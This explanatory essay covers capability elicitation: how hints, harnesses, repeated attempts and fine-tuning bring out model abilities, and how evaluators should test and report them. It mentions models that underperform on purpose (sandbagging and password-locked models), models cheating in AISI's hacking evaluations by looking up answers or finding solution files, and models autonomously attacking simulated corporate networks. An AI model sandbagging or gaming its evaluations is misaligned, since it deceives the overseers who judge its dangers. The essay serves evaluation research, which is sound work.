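Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, ran the experiment that this comparison needs. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash 100 problems of each of four types, with no hint, with the right answer or with a wrong one. The hint attributed the answer to a professor. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 100, counting any response in the wrong format as a failure:

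| Model and problems | No hint | True hint | False hint | Failures repaired | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competition mathematics (AIME) | 17 | 46 | 17 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics (GSM-Hard) | 67 | 74 | 72 | 21% | None |
| GPT-4o, advanced mathematics (MATH-500) | 77 | 86 | 74 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, logic | 31 | 53 | 31 | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini, competition mathematics (AIME) | 50 | 67 | 22 | 34% | 56% |
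| Gemini, school mathematics (GSM-Hard) | 66 | 84 | 40 | 53% | 39% |
| Gemini, advanced mathematics (MATH-500) | 86 | 89 | 71 | 21% | 17% |
| Gemini, logic | 38 | 75 | 32 | 60% | 16% |

The last two columns show net changes, and differences of a few problems could be due to chance. Marioriyad and colleagues calculate accuracy only over responses in the required format, which makes some of Gemini's losses look much smaller than they do in the table. On the competition problems, only 35 of Gemini's 100 responses to false hints had the right format, compared with 73 when there was no hint. If some of the badly formatted responses contained the right answer, the table overstates these losses.

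On mathematics, Gemini's results are roughly what copying the hints would produce. GPT-4o gained from true hints and lost almost nothing to false ones, which copying would not explain. It might have been checking each hint and rejecting the wrong ones. Some false hints would have been easy to reject, because the experimenters made them by multiplying the right answer by a random number and adding a second random number.

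But GPT-4o might also have copied the hint only when it was stuck. A false hint would then replace one wrong answer with another, and the score would not change. Its reasoning doesn't show whether this happened, because it mentioned the true hint in only 4% of its responses to the competition problems.

The form of the hint mattered too. When the professor's answer to a school problem was an unsolved expression with four operations, a true hint raised GPT-4o's score from 67 to 71 and a false one lowered it to 40. GPT-4o may have been worse at rejecting false expressions than false numbers because it had to work out an expression before comparing it with its own result.

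An experimenter can test whether a solver checks hints or just copies them when stuck by using only problems that the solver fails without help. The experimenter suggests the right answer in some attempts and a wrong one in others, then counts how often the solver gives the suggested answer. A solver that copies when stuck will accept both equally often, while one that can judge the suggestions will accept more of the right ones. Redwood found that models follow right hints more often than wrong ones, but this doesn't show that they can judge hints. Redwood counted right hints only on questions that a model had failed, but counted wrong hints on nearly all questions, including many where the model already knew the answer.

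A pointer hint contains no answer to copy, so a false version has to point to the wrong source. On the factory problem, the experimenter could tell GPT-4 to use the dolphin story. If GPT-4 still split the supplies among several routes, the original hint probably didn't work by directing it to the radiation story.

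## Does success after a hint show that the ability was already there?

GPT-4 solved the factory problem once in 15 runs without a hint and every time with one. It is tempting to conclude that it had the ability all along. That argument has three premises:

1. The solver failed without help.
2. The hint did not contain the solution.
3. The solver succeeded with the hint.

Success after a hint suggests that the solver already had the ability, provided the solution didn't come from the hint. The evidence is weaker if the solver had failed only once without the hint, if the hint contained half of the solution, or if the solver succeeded only once, since a single success may be luck.

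The conclusion that the ability was already there also doesn't specify which ability the solver had. In Gick and Holyoak's 1980 study, most students could use the story about the general after a hint, but few thought of using it without one. If reasoning by analogy includes thinking of the relevant story, the students who needed the hint had only part of that ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. Most hints fall between these two cases, so the definition helps only a little.

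Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this view, a hint that only gets GPT-4 to attempt the intended task doesn't supply any of the ability being tested. But it is debatable whether looking for a useful story is part of trying to solve the factory problem or part of solving it.

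### How much a hint narrows the search

Counting bits is one way to make the second premise precise. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so telling a solver which of two stories to use supplies one bit. The first letter of a word supplies about 4.7 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely.

A few bits can be most of a solution. Suppose that a problem takes five steps, and that a solver gets each of four routine steps right 90% of the time but thinks of the fifth only 1% of the time. Then

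rate without the hint = 0.9⁴ × 0.01 = 0.7%

rate when someone names the fifth step = 0.9⁴ = 66%

The hint multiplies the success rate by 100, a gain of 6.6 bits. Making success certain would have taken 7.3 bits. By this measure, the hint supplied about 90% of the missing information, although the solver still did four of the five steps.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether missing information can explain a failure. A solver without the hint could guess what the hint would have been and act on the guess. With *n* possible hints, the guess would be right one time in *n*, so a solver that made full use of what it had should succeed at least this often:

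lowest rate expected without the hint = rate with the hint ÷ *n*

| Solver and hint | Possible hints | Rate with the hint | Lowest rate expected without it | Actual rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, factory problem: use a story | 2 (use one or don't) | 100% | 50% | 7% |
| Students of 1980: a story may help | 2 (one may help or none does) | 92% | 46% | 20% |
| Models in Xia and colleagues' English word test: first letter | 26 | 62% | 2% | 11% |

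GPT-4 did much worse than it would have by guessing that the stories mattered. Lack of information therefore doesn't explain its failure, and the hint got it to use something it already had. The students' results suggest the same, but with only 15 students in the unhinted group, their true rate could have been as high as 48%. In the word test, the models did better without the letter than a guesser would, so the letter's information could account for the entire gain. The models may still have known the words already, but we can't tell from this test.

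The count of two is debatable because it assumes that the solver was choosing only between using the stories and ignoring them. If a person might draw on any of a thousand things in memory, the same hint provides about ten bits, and the lowest expected rate falls to about 0.1%. Two is easier to defend for GPT-4, whose prompt contained little besides two stories and a puzzle.

Some help supplies no information. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go through more or fewer rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The extra rounds gave it no new information, so the second premise holds completely.

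### One hint for many problems

Success on thousands of different problems with the same short hint is much better evidence that the solver already had the ability than success on one problem with a hint written for it. The short hint can't contain thousands of solutions, whereas a hint written for one problem can contain most of its solution.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that makes this idea exact for training. Before a model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. They then compare the total with the surprise that remains on new examples after training:

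information absorbed = total surprise during training − *n* × average surprise on new examples afterwards

Here *n* is the number of training examples. If the answers are random, the model can learn nothing that helps with new examples, and the result averages zero. If the model already knows how to do the task, it may need to learn very little from the examples. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show a model that already knows how to add which of these the questioner wants.

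*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that a few bits from a single example could sometimes bring out a large share of a model's best performance. Reaching a comparable level by teaching a model something new took orders of magnitude more information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Most of the skill was probably in the model already, since so few parameters could hardly store a complex skill.

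### Production and mediation deficiencies

Developmental psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they asked why young children don't use memory strategies that help older ones. John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky (1966) pointed to several pictures in turn and, after a short delay, asked children to point to them in the same order. An experimenter trained in lip-reading watched for whether the children named the pictures to themselves during the delay. About 10% of kindergarteners did, compared with 60% of second graders and 85% of fifth graders.

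In a 1967 follow-up, Terrence Keeney, S. R. Cannizzo and Flavell asked first graders who hadn't named the pictures to whisper the names. These children then remembered about as well as those who had named the pictures unprompted. Flavell used the term *production deficiency* for this pattern, in which a child doesn't use a strategy unprompted but benefits when told to use it. Hayne Reese had described a different pattern in 1962, a *mediation deficiency*, in which a child produces the right words but doesn't perform better as a result.

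A hint can reveal whether a solver has a production deficiency or a mediation deficiency. The students in the 1980 study had something like a production deficiency. The business students who named the radiation story but still couldn't solve the factory problem were closer to having a mediation deficiency.

Flavell's terms don't establish what a child knew beforehand. Telling children to whisper the names gives them the whole strategy, so their success showed that they could carry it out and that it helped them, but not that they would ever have thought of it. In general, success after help is evidence only about the steps that the help left to the solver. Even that success may not last, since more than half of the children who had needed the instruction stopped whispering when the experimenters let them choose whether to whisper.

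### Scoring how much help someone needs

In the 1980s, Joseph Campione and Ann Brown measured how much help a child needed, rather than treating an ability as either present or absent. Their method, graduated prompting, is a form of dynamic assessment, in which the examiner teaches during the test. The examiner starts with a general hint and gives a more specific one each time the child is still stuck. The last hint more or less gives the solution. The score is the number of hints used.

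Suppose a child has to continue the series N G O H P I Q J. The series alternates between two alphabetical runs, N O P Q and G H I J, so the next letters are R K S L. An early hint might ask whether any letters seem to belong together, and a later one might point out N, O, P and Q. A child who needs only the first hint was closer to the solution than one who needs both. The examiner then gives new problems, some with altered rules, and again counts how many hints the child needs.

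Campione and Brown found that the number of hints children needed predicted how much they would improve from a first test to a final one, even after controlling for IQ and the first score. The number needed on the altered problems was especially informative. Two children with the same ordinary score could therefore differ in how ready they were to learn.

However, the hint count already measures something close to improvement in a session with help, so predicting schoolwork is a harder test. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of dynamic assessment in 2008 and found that it predicted scores on tests of specific material better than it predicted either scores on broad standardised tests or teachers' judgements. Predictions were also better when the help didn't depend on the child's responses, which suggests that tailoring help to each child can make scores harder to compare.

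A simple count also gives every hint equal weight, although the fourth may supply far more of the solution than the first three together. It also relies on the assumption that a solver who succeeds with three hints would succeed with four, which Fan and colleagues found was often false for a model.

### A hint compared with more attempts

The first premise, that the solver failed, depends on how many times it tried. Qwen2.5-72B missed "unilateralism" 41 times in total when it had no letter, and even that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

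1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 7% | 52% | 99.9% |

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually look incapable if it is tested once, but it will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If a hint raises its success rate to 60%, one attempt with the hint is about as likely to succeed as 46 attempts without it are to include a success. Such a hint makes the model more reliable at something it can already do occasionally, and this fairly describes GPT-4 on the factory problem.

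The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 2% over 100 problems might solve two of them every time and never solve the other 98, in which case further attempts would add nothing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies problems by a model's chance of solving each one, from practically impossible to reliably solved. A 2% chance on a given problem lies between these. Harding and Sharadin's definition also requires reliable success, so a model with that chance wouldn't yet have the capability in their sense.

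Repeated attempts are also much less useful when nobody can pick out the successful one. A factory manager with 100 proposals, for instance, has no answer key. If two are right, choosing at random succeeds 2% of the time, and choosing the most common proposal may be worse if the model keeps making the same mistake. A hint that makes most proposals right improves the manager's chance of choosing a right one, which extra attempts don't.

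Guessing can look like ability when a checker accepts a correct answer from any of several tries. Someone who guesses at random each time among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

### Models with a skill that researchers have hidden

Usually nobody knows for certain whether a model had a skill before the hint. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the performance without the password.

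Fine-tuning, or further training, on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, so it is very unlikely that they worked by supplying the answers. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score.

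When the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, recovery depended on the locked model sometimes producing a good answer, because there was otherwise nothing to reward in training. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that naturally hidden skills might be harder to recover. In a small test, models that had learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

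The best method for recovering a hidden skill also depends on how it was hidden. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared methods on models that perform below their ability. With password-locked models, worked examples in the prompt recovered more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning recovered more when training had instead disrupted the models' internal processing. An evaluator who tried only one method could therefore miss a skill the model has.

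Fine-tuning on right answers might still teach a skill instead of revealing it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by rewarding answers at random, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. They used arithmetic problems and saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 from different stages of its training.

A version of the model from the end of the main training stage scored 2.5%. Rewarding right answers raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards added only 4.3 points. A slightly later version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. The later version evidently needed much less help to do arithmetic.

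But four of its eight runs accounted for most of that gain, and random rewards lowered the average score of some other late versions. Mao and colleagues also caution that the model may only have learned to produce right answers more consistently, which would be like a hint that turns occasional success into reliable success.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random text. When they put an instruction to solve a maths problem above the text, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so the model's ability to do the problems must have come from elsewhere. But the researchers needed the right answers to identify the best run, so someone without an answer key shouldn't expect to get 68.5%.

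### Controls that separate revealing from supplying

An experimenter can test the second premise directly by changing the hint, the problem or the solver.

| Control | If the solver succeeds | If the solver fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hint without its source | The hint was enough, or the solver knew the solution from elsewhere | The solver needed the source, so the hint did not contain the whole solution |
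| An irrelevant hint of the same length | Extra text or another attempt may explain the gain | The content of the original hint mattered |
| A new problem of the same kind, with no hint | The solver can now use the method unprompted | The solver still needs a hint, or the first hint supplied only the first answer |
| The original hint, given to a solver known to lack the ability | The hint supplies the solution | The hint is not enough by itself |

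For the controls in the first two rows, the experimenter should compare success rates with those for the original hint and for no hint, because a control may produce part of the gain. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that work with both images and text. It scores models on a task when the information the task depends on is missing, correct or false. If a model does better with false information than with none, some of the benefit comes from having guidance, whether or not it is correct.

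The new problem also needs a comparison group of solvers who never got the first hint. Without one, success might only mean that the new problem is easier. Success also doesn't show whether a solver remembered the method or just learned it, since either way the solver now has it. With a model, the new problem has to come in the same conversation as the hint.

The last control is the most direct, but it works only if the help is limited. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for hidden behaviours, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, rather than skills. The researchers trained models with and without a hidden behaviour on examples of it, allowing only a fraction of the trainable parameters to change. When the fraction was very small, neither group learned much. At intermediate fractions,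 usually between 3% and 25%, the models that already had the behaviour learned it much more readily than the others. When all the parameters could change, the difference largely disappeared because the other models learned it too.

The same should be true of hints. A sufficiently detailed hint will let even a solver without the ability succeed, so the comparison will not show who had it beforehand. An experimenter should therefore start with the smallest hint that helps the solver being tested and check that it does not also help a solver who lacks the ability.

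## What should capability evaluators do about hints and scaffolds?

People who test an AI model before release usually care more about what users could do with it than about whether an ability was already in the model. If an attacker can break into a company's network using a model, some software and a well-written prompt, it hardly matters whether the prompt revealed the skill or supplied part of it. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how much help users will give the model, and provide about as much during testing.

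Evaluators can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model that fails on a plain prompt may look harmless, even though a patient user with tools and a few days to experiment would get much better results. But if evaluators write hints while looking at the answers, the model may look far more capable than it will be for anyone who doesn't have those answers.

One reasonable rule is to allow any help that the intended user could provide without knowing the solution. This rule clearly allows a harness that runs code and returns error messages. It excludes the hints on Puzzling Stack Exchange, because the people who wrote them had set the puzzles. The hint that helped GPT-4 with the factory problem is harder to classify. A manager with two case studies might well tell the model to use them, but a manager with a thousand wouldn't know that any of them was relevant.

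### Protocols for elicitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published an outline of its own method in July 2025. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist, which comes to roughly these steps:

1. Choose a baseline for comparison, such as the score on a plain prompt.
2. Decide how to analyse the results, and run a small pilot study.
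3. Keep the problems for improving the prompts separate from those for the final score, and watch for differences between the two sets.
4. Look for glaring failures and fix them.
5. Give the model suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including chain-of-thought.
6. Record the results in a standard format, including those of techniques that didn't work.

Part of the gain from trying many prompts is luck, so researchers need new problems for the final score. A record of failed techniques is also useful because it shows how long the search was. A single score can't represent all malicious users, who, as AISI points out, differ in their prompting skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

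NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the UK, the US and the European Union, has since published more detailed advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the problems into three groups. Evaluators try things out by hand on two to five problems, tune the prompts and settings on 70–80%, and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody should look at during tuning.

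The percentages are only a starting point, and they can leave too few problems for the final score. A benchmark of 100 problems would leave about 25. If the model solved half of them, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, much larger than the effect of most single hints on puzzles.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published an example protocol with a similar division in 2024. Evaluators improve the prompts, harness and fine-tuning on development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They can stop making improvements when another team could no longer "rapidly and predictably improve" the test score. The protocol also requires a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task.

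METR wanted someone to read every run that did not get full marks and work out why. If the cause was a broken task, a scoring error or a fault in the harness, the failure was weak evidence about the model. Evaluators should read successful runs as well, because checking only failures can only raise the score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking skills. NAAIMES lists common shortcuts, such as looking up benchmark answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment, which is in effect an unintended content hint.

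The 2024 protocol turned the results into a time horizon. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to over a month of working time at level 6, with each level four times as long as the one before. The calculation was

*L* = the sum of the model's average success rates at each level

*H* = 4^*L* ÷ 60

where *H* is the horizon in hours. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above that. *L* is then 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours. Suppose that a better harness raised the 50% to 70% and the 10% to 40%. *L* would rise by 0.5, and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

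METR therefore wanted evaluators to add a safety margin to the score before comparing it with a danger threshold, to allow for improvements that might come later, such as from several more months of elicitation. The right margin depended on the decision, because a company that publishes a model's weights has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do, whereas a company that keeps them private has more control.

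### How much elicitation changes a score

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. Individual results vary widely. A code tool brought GPT-4 to roughly human level on the scrambled-alphabet analogies. An explanation of the picture puzzles raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 20 points but lowered the scores of several weaker models. Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often restored most of a deliberately hidden coding skill, but the researchers knew there was a skill to recover.

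For agents that work on long tasks, the token limit may matter more than the wording of the prompt. On two simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Getting this improvement took money but no special skill. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving, probably because newer models make better use of a long run, so a low limit understates their abilities more.

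The number of attempts also matters. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A single attempt would probably have failed, but if each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one. Readers can work this out for themselves when the report includes the number of attempts, the average progress and the token limit.

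Unequal elicitation can also distort comparisons between models. The Decoder reported that AISI's tests may slightly underestimate models with openly available weights because AISI had not tuned those models for its evaluations. Underestimating these models is a concern because anyone can modify them and nobody can recall them. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case better prompts might not raise its score.

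### A harness can change the question

A harness can also lower a score, sometimes by altering the test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, once with a direct prompt and once with each of three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether the model refuses the right requests.

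In the first harness, called ReAct, the model could reason in several rounds and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer before the model finalised it. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no real difference. The ReAct result is less informative than it looks, because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of those runs and got no further rounds without a tool call. In the other runs, ReAct was little more than a differently worded prompt.

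The third harness, map-reduce, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. It has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. When the model split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies working on the parts treated them as open-ended questions. A final step then had to use their work to choose among options the copies had not been given.

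Gringras also compared the two question formats. Removing the answer options raised scores by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on social bias, but lowered them by 9.2 on a general knowledge test. A model could score 90% on bias with the options and 99% without them. On this evidence, open-ended questions should have made the models look safer on bias and sycophancy, so the format alone can't explain why map-reduce did harm. A more likely cause is the mismatch between open-ended work and a multiple-choice final answer.

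Some of the difference between formats may come from scoring. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones. Scoring also mattered elsewhere in the experiment, where four of the five exploratory findings would have come out differently if Gringras had identified refusals by searching for key phrases instead of using a model as judge.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration separately. That is sound advice, but it requires a lot of testing, since six models, four setups and four benchmarks already make 96 combinations. A developer can at least start with the configuration it plans to sell. Gringras also built the test software largely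 with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks others to repeat the work with a different model.

### What companies commit to

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. The definitions sometimes state how much help the model may receive. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". This excludes step-by-step guidance from a person, but it doesn't specify which tools the model may have, how many tokens it may use or how many attempts it gets, any of which could determine whether it reaches the level.

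Outside reviewers have found the frameworks vague more generally. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The median for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39%.

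Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A similar phrase about elicitation would let a company decide how much effort to make, which could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The wording may also have legal consequences, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

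These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could do better or worse in practice. Stelling and colleagues also observe that a new harness can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A commitment to good elicitation before release is therefore incomplete unless the company also promises to test again later.

### A head start that nobody planned

In December 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which the models got help by accident. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models can discover and exploit a way to attack a carefully secured company network. The network, called Zero Energy, was a simulation. Its builders had included no deliberate weakness, unlike in AISI's earlier tests. These are the results, with times and costs as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the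 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

However, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Their cyber safeguards were also switched off, and no security team was watching the network.

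To see what the score still shows, suppose that a complete attack has two stages. The model gets its first foothold with probability *a*, and from there it takes over the network with probability *b*. Then

rate for a complete attack = *a* × *b*

The test measured something close to *b*. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, so *b* is high for GPT-6.2 Astra on this network. The runs provide almost no evidence about *a*.

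Even a low value of *a* might not be reassuring. If the model got in on 10% of attempts and then always succeeded, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one complete attack and would cost less than $4,000 at the median price. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failed ones, which is optimistic on a network with active defenders. If a network has no entry point that the model can find, more attempts won't help.

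Thesis9's account implies that all three models had the same head start. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the extra access was not enough by itself. Most of the work must have remained, and only the two newer models could do it. AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it appears in the table.

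Whether the head start was fair depends on the attacker. The test was realistic for criminals who have stolen an employee's laptop, since they already have a foothold, but too generous for an attacker starting from outside. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right about elicitation, since better prompts or longer runs might well have produced even faster attacks. But the results don't show the least the models could do from outside, because the models never had to break in.

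AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the Critical level. That seems reasonable, although the error weakens the evidence for the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's definition. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version of the network, which in effect means running the test with and without the hint.

### A test with people and models

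A small experiment with invented numbers shows how evaluators could measure the effect of a hint on people and models together. The experimenter writes 40 new problems and, for each, three short texts, one of which describes a similar problem and its solution. Every solver reads the three texts and then gets the problem in one of three conditions:

- no hint
- a relevant hint: "One of the texts you have just read may help."
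- an irrelevant hint: "The whole of the problem is printed on this page."

The irrelevant hint is about as long as the relevant one but doesn't mention the texts, because a sentence such as "The texts were all about the same length" might remind solvers of them and so act as a pointer.

The experimenter recruits 1,200 people, so that ten attempt each problem in each condition. Each person gets only one problem, because someone who has read the relevant hint can't forget it. Each model attempts every problem 20 times in each condition, always in a new conversation. People and models read the same words and give one best answer, and people get a bonus if theirs is right. Two markers score the answers without knowing who wrote them or which hint the solver had.

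Suppose that these are the solving rates:

| Solver | No hint | Irrelevant hint | Relevant hint | Relevant minus none | Relevant minus irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 33% | 50% | 20 | 17 |
| Model A | 20% | 38% | 55% | 35 | 17 |
| Model B | 45% | 30% | 60% | 15 | 30 |

The relevant hint raised model A's success rate by 35 points and people's by 20, while the irrelevant hint raised them by 18 and three. The content of the hint therefore added 17 points for both, and for both the relevant hint doubled the odds of success compared with the irrelevant one. Without the irrelevant hint, the experimenter would conclude that the hint helps model A much more than it helps people. Model A's extra gain comes from having any added sentence, perhaps because the sentence makes it reason for longer, which the experimenter could check by comparing the lengths of its answers.

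The relevant hint raised Model B's score by 15 points, and the irrelevant one lowered it by 15. The resulting 30-point difference is the largest of any model, but it overstates how well Model B uses good advice because half of it is harm from the irrelevant hint. Model B seems to be easily distracted, and a user whose prompts contain a lot of unrelated material should expect less from it than the 45% it scores with no hint.

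The comparisons are also uncertain. For each problem, the experimenter can subtract people's gain from model A's gain. Suppose that these differences vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 40 points. The margin of error for their average is then

1.96 × 40 ÷ √40 ≈ 12 points

Model A's advantage of 15 points over people is therefore probably real, but it could be from 3 to 27 points. With ten problems, the margin of error would be about 25 points, and the advantage could easily be due to chance. Running the model 200 times on each problem instead of 20 would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the problems and from having only ten people in each group. The two figures of 17 are just as uncertain, so the experiment would not show that people and model A use the hint equally well.

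The right score to use, of the three, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company's staff will paste in documents and ask a question, model A's 20% is the best estimate. If the company can add a standing instruction to look for relevant documents, 55% is closer, provided staff usually have something relevant to paste in. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should start from the 55% and try to raise it, because an attacker can easily add a general instruction to use the texts without knowing the answer.

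### What to report

Standards for reporting such results are recent. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary, and NAAIMES builds on it.

Readers need the exact prompts, including the instructions inside the harness. Gringras could not separate the effect of a harness's structure from that of its internal prompts, and readers given only a summary such as "we used a multi-agent setup" would have the same difficulty. NAAIMES also recommends recording the model version, the company that served it, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. Evaluators should record every change to the prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results, and they should keep the settings they rejected.

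Evaluators who include hints in a prompt should report who wrote them and whether the writer knew the answers. General guidance on elicitation tends to omit this because it mostly covers prompts used for a whole benchmark. When hints are written for individual problems, however, the writer's identity and knowledge can change what the result means. For example, Gemini had seen the final answers when it wrote its hints for the mathematics problems, so they may have helped more than hints from a writer who hadn't.

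The report should also give the number of attempts and explain how the evaluators combined them, since one attempt, the average of ten and the best of ten measure different things. If a person or program picked the best answer, the report should say whether they had the answer key. It should show scores with and without help side by side, each with its margin of error, because a reader who sees only the higher score can't tell whether the model needed the help.

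Comparisons with people require the same care. NAAIMES asks for validated and statistically robust human baselines, but the people in a large, carefully collected sample can still have had much more help than the model, as did the students who practised on 40 sentences and got feedback after every answer. Evaluators should therefore report the instructions, practice items, feedback, time limit and payment that people received, and whether people could look back at earlier material or use tools. If evaluators improved the model's instructions after a pilot study, they should say whether they did the same for people.

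Most of this can be reported in a few sentences, as in this example for model A in the invented experiment. The experimenter, who knew the solutions, wrote the texts and one general hint for all 40 problems. For each problem and condition, the model gave one answer in each of 20 separate conversations, with no tools. It solved 20% of the problems with no hint, 38% with the irrelevant hint and 55% with the relevant one. People read the same words, had no practice or feedback, and could look back at the texts.

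Evaluators can also publish their plan before they collect any data, which NAAIMES describes as best practice. This makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives a welcome result, and it lets readers see any later changes to the plan. Gringras published a plan and still had to list several departures from it, including one concerning a benchmark that turned out not to test safety.

### The case against standard elicitation

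Giving every model the same prompt would make scores easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The second model's score is then a poor measure of what it could do with better instructions. Lewis and Mitchell found this when they gave models the instructions they had written for people. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often fail to transfer between models or tasks.

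Standard methods also go out of date. A standard written in 2022 might well have required "think step by step", which adds little for models that reason anyway. Developers who know the official harness can train models to do especially well in it, and a company that wants a low score could follow the standard exactly and make no further effort. Publishing every prompt is also risky when the test concerns something dangerous, because attackers could use the most effective prompts.

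Giving companies complete freedom over elicitation is no better. METR warned in 2024 that companies under pressure might redesign their evaluations to get the result they wanted. A company that can choose both the model and the elicitation method can make a rival's model look weak without changing any test questions, by spending a month on its own model's prompts and an afternoon on the rival's.

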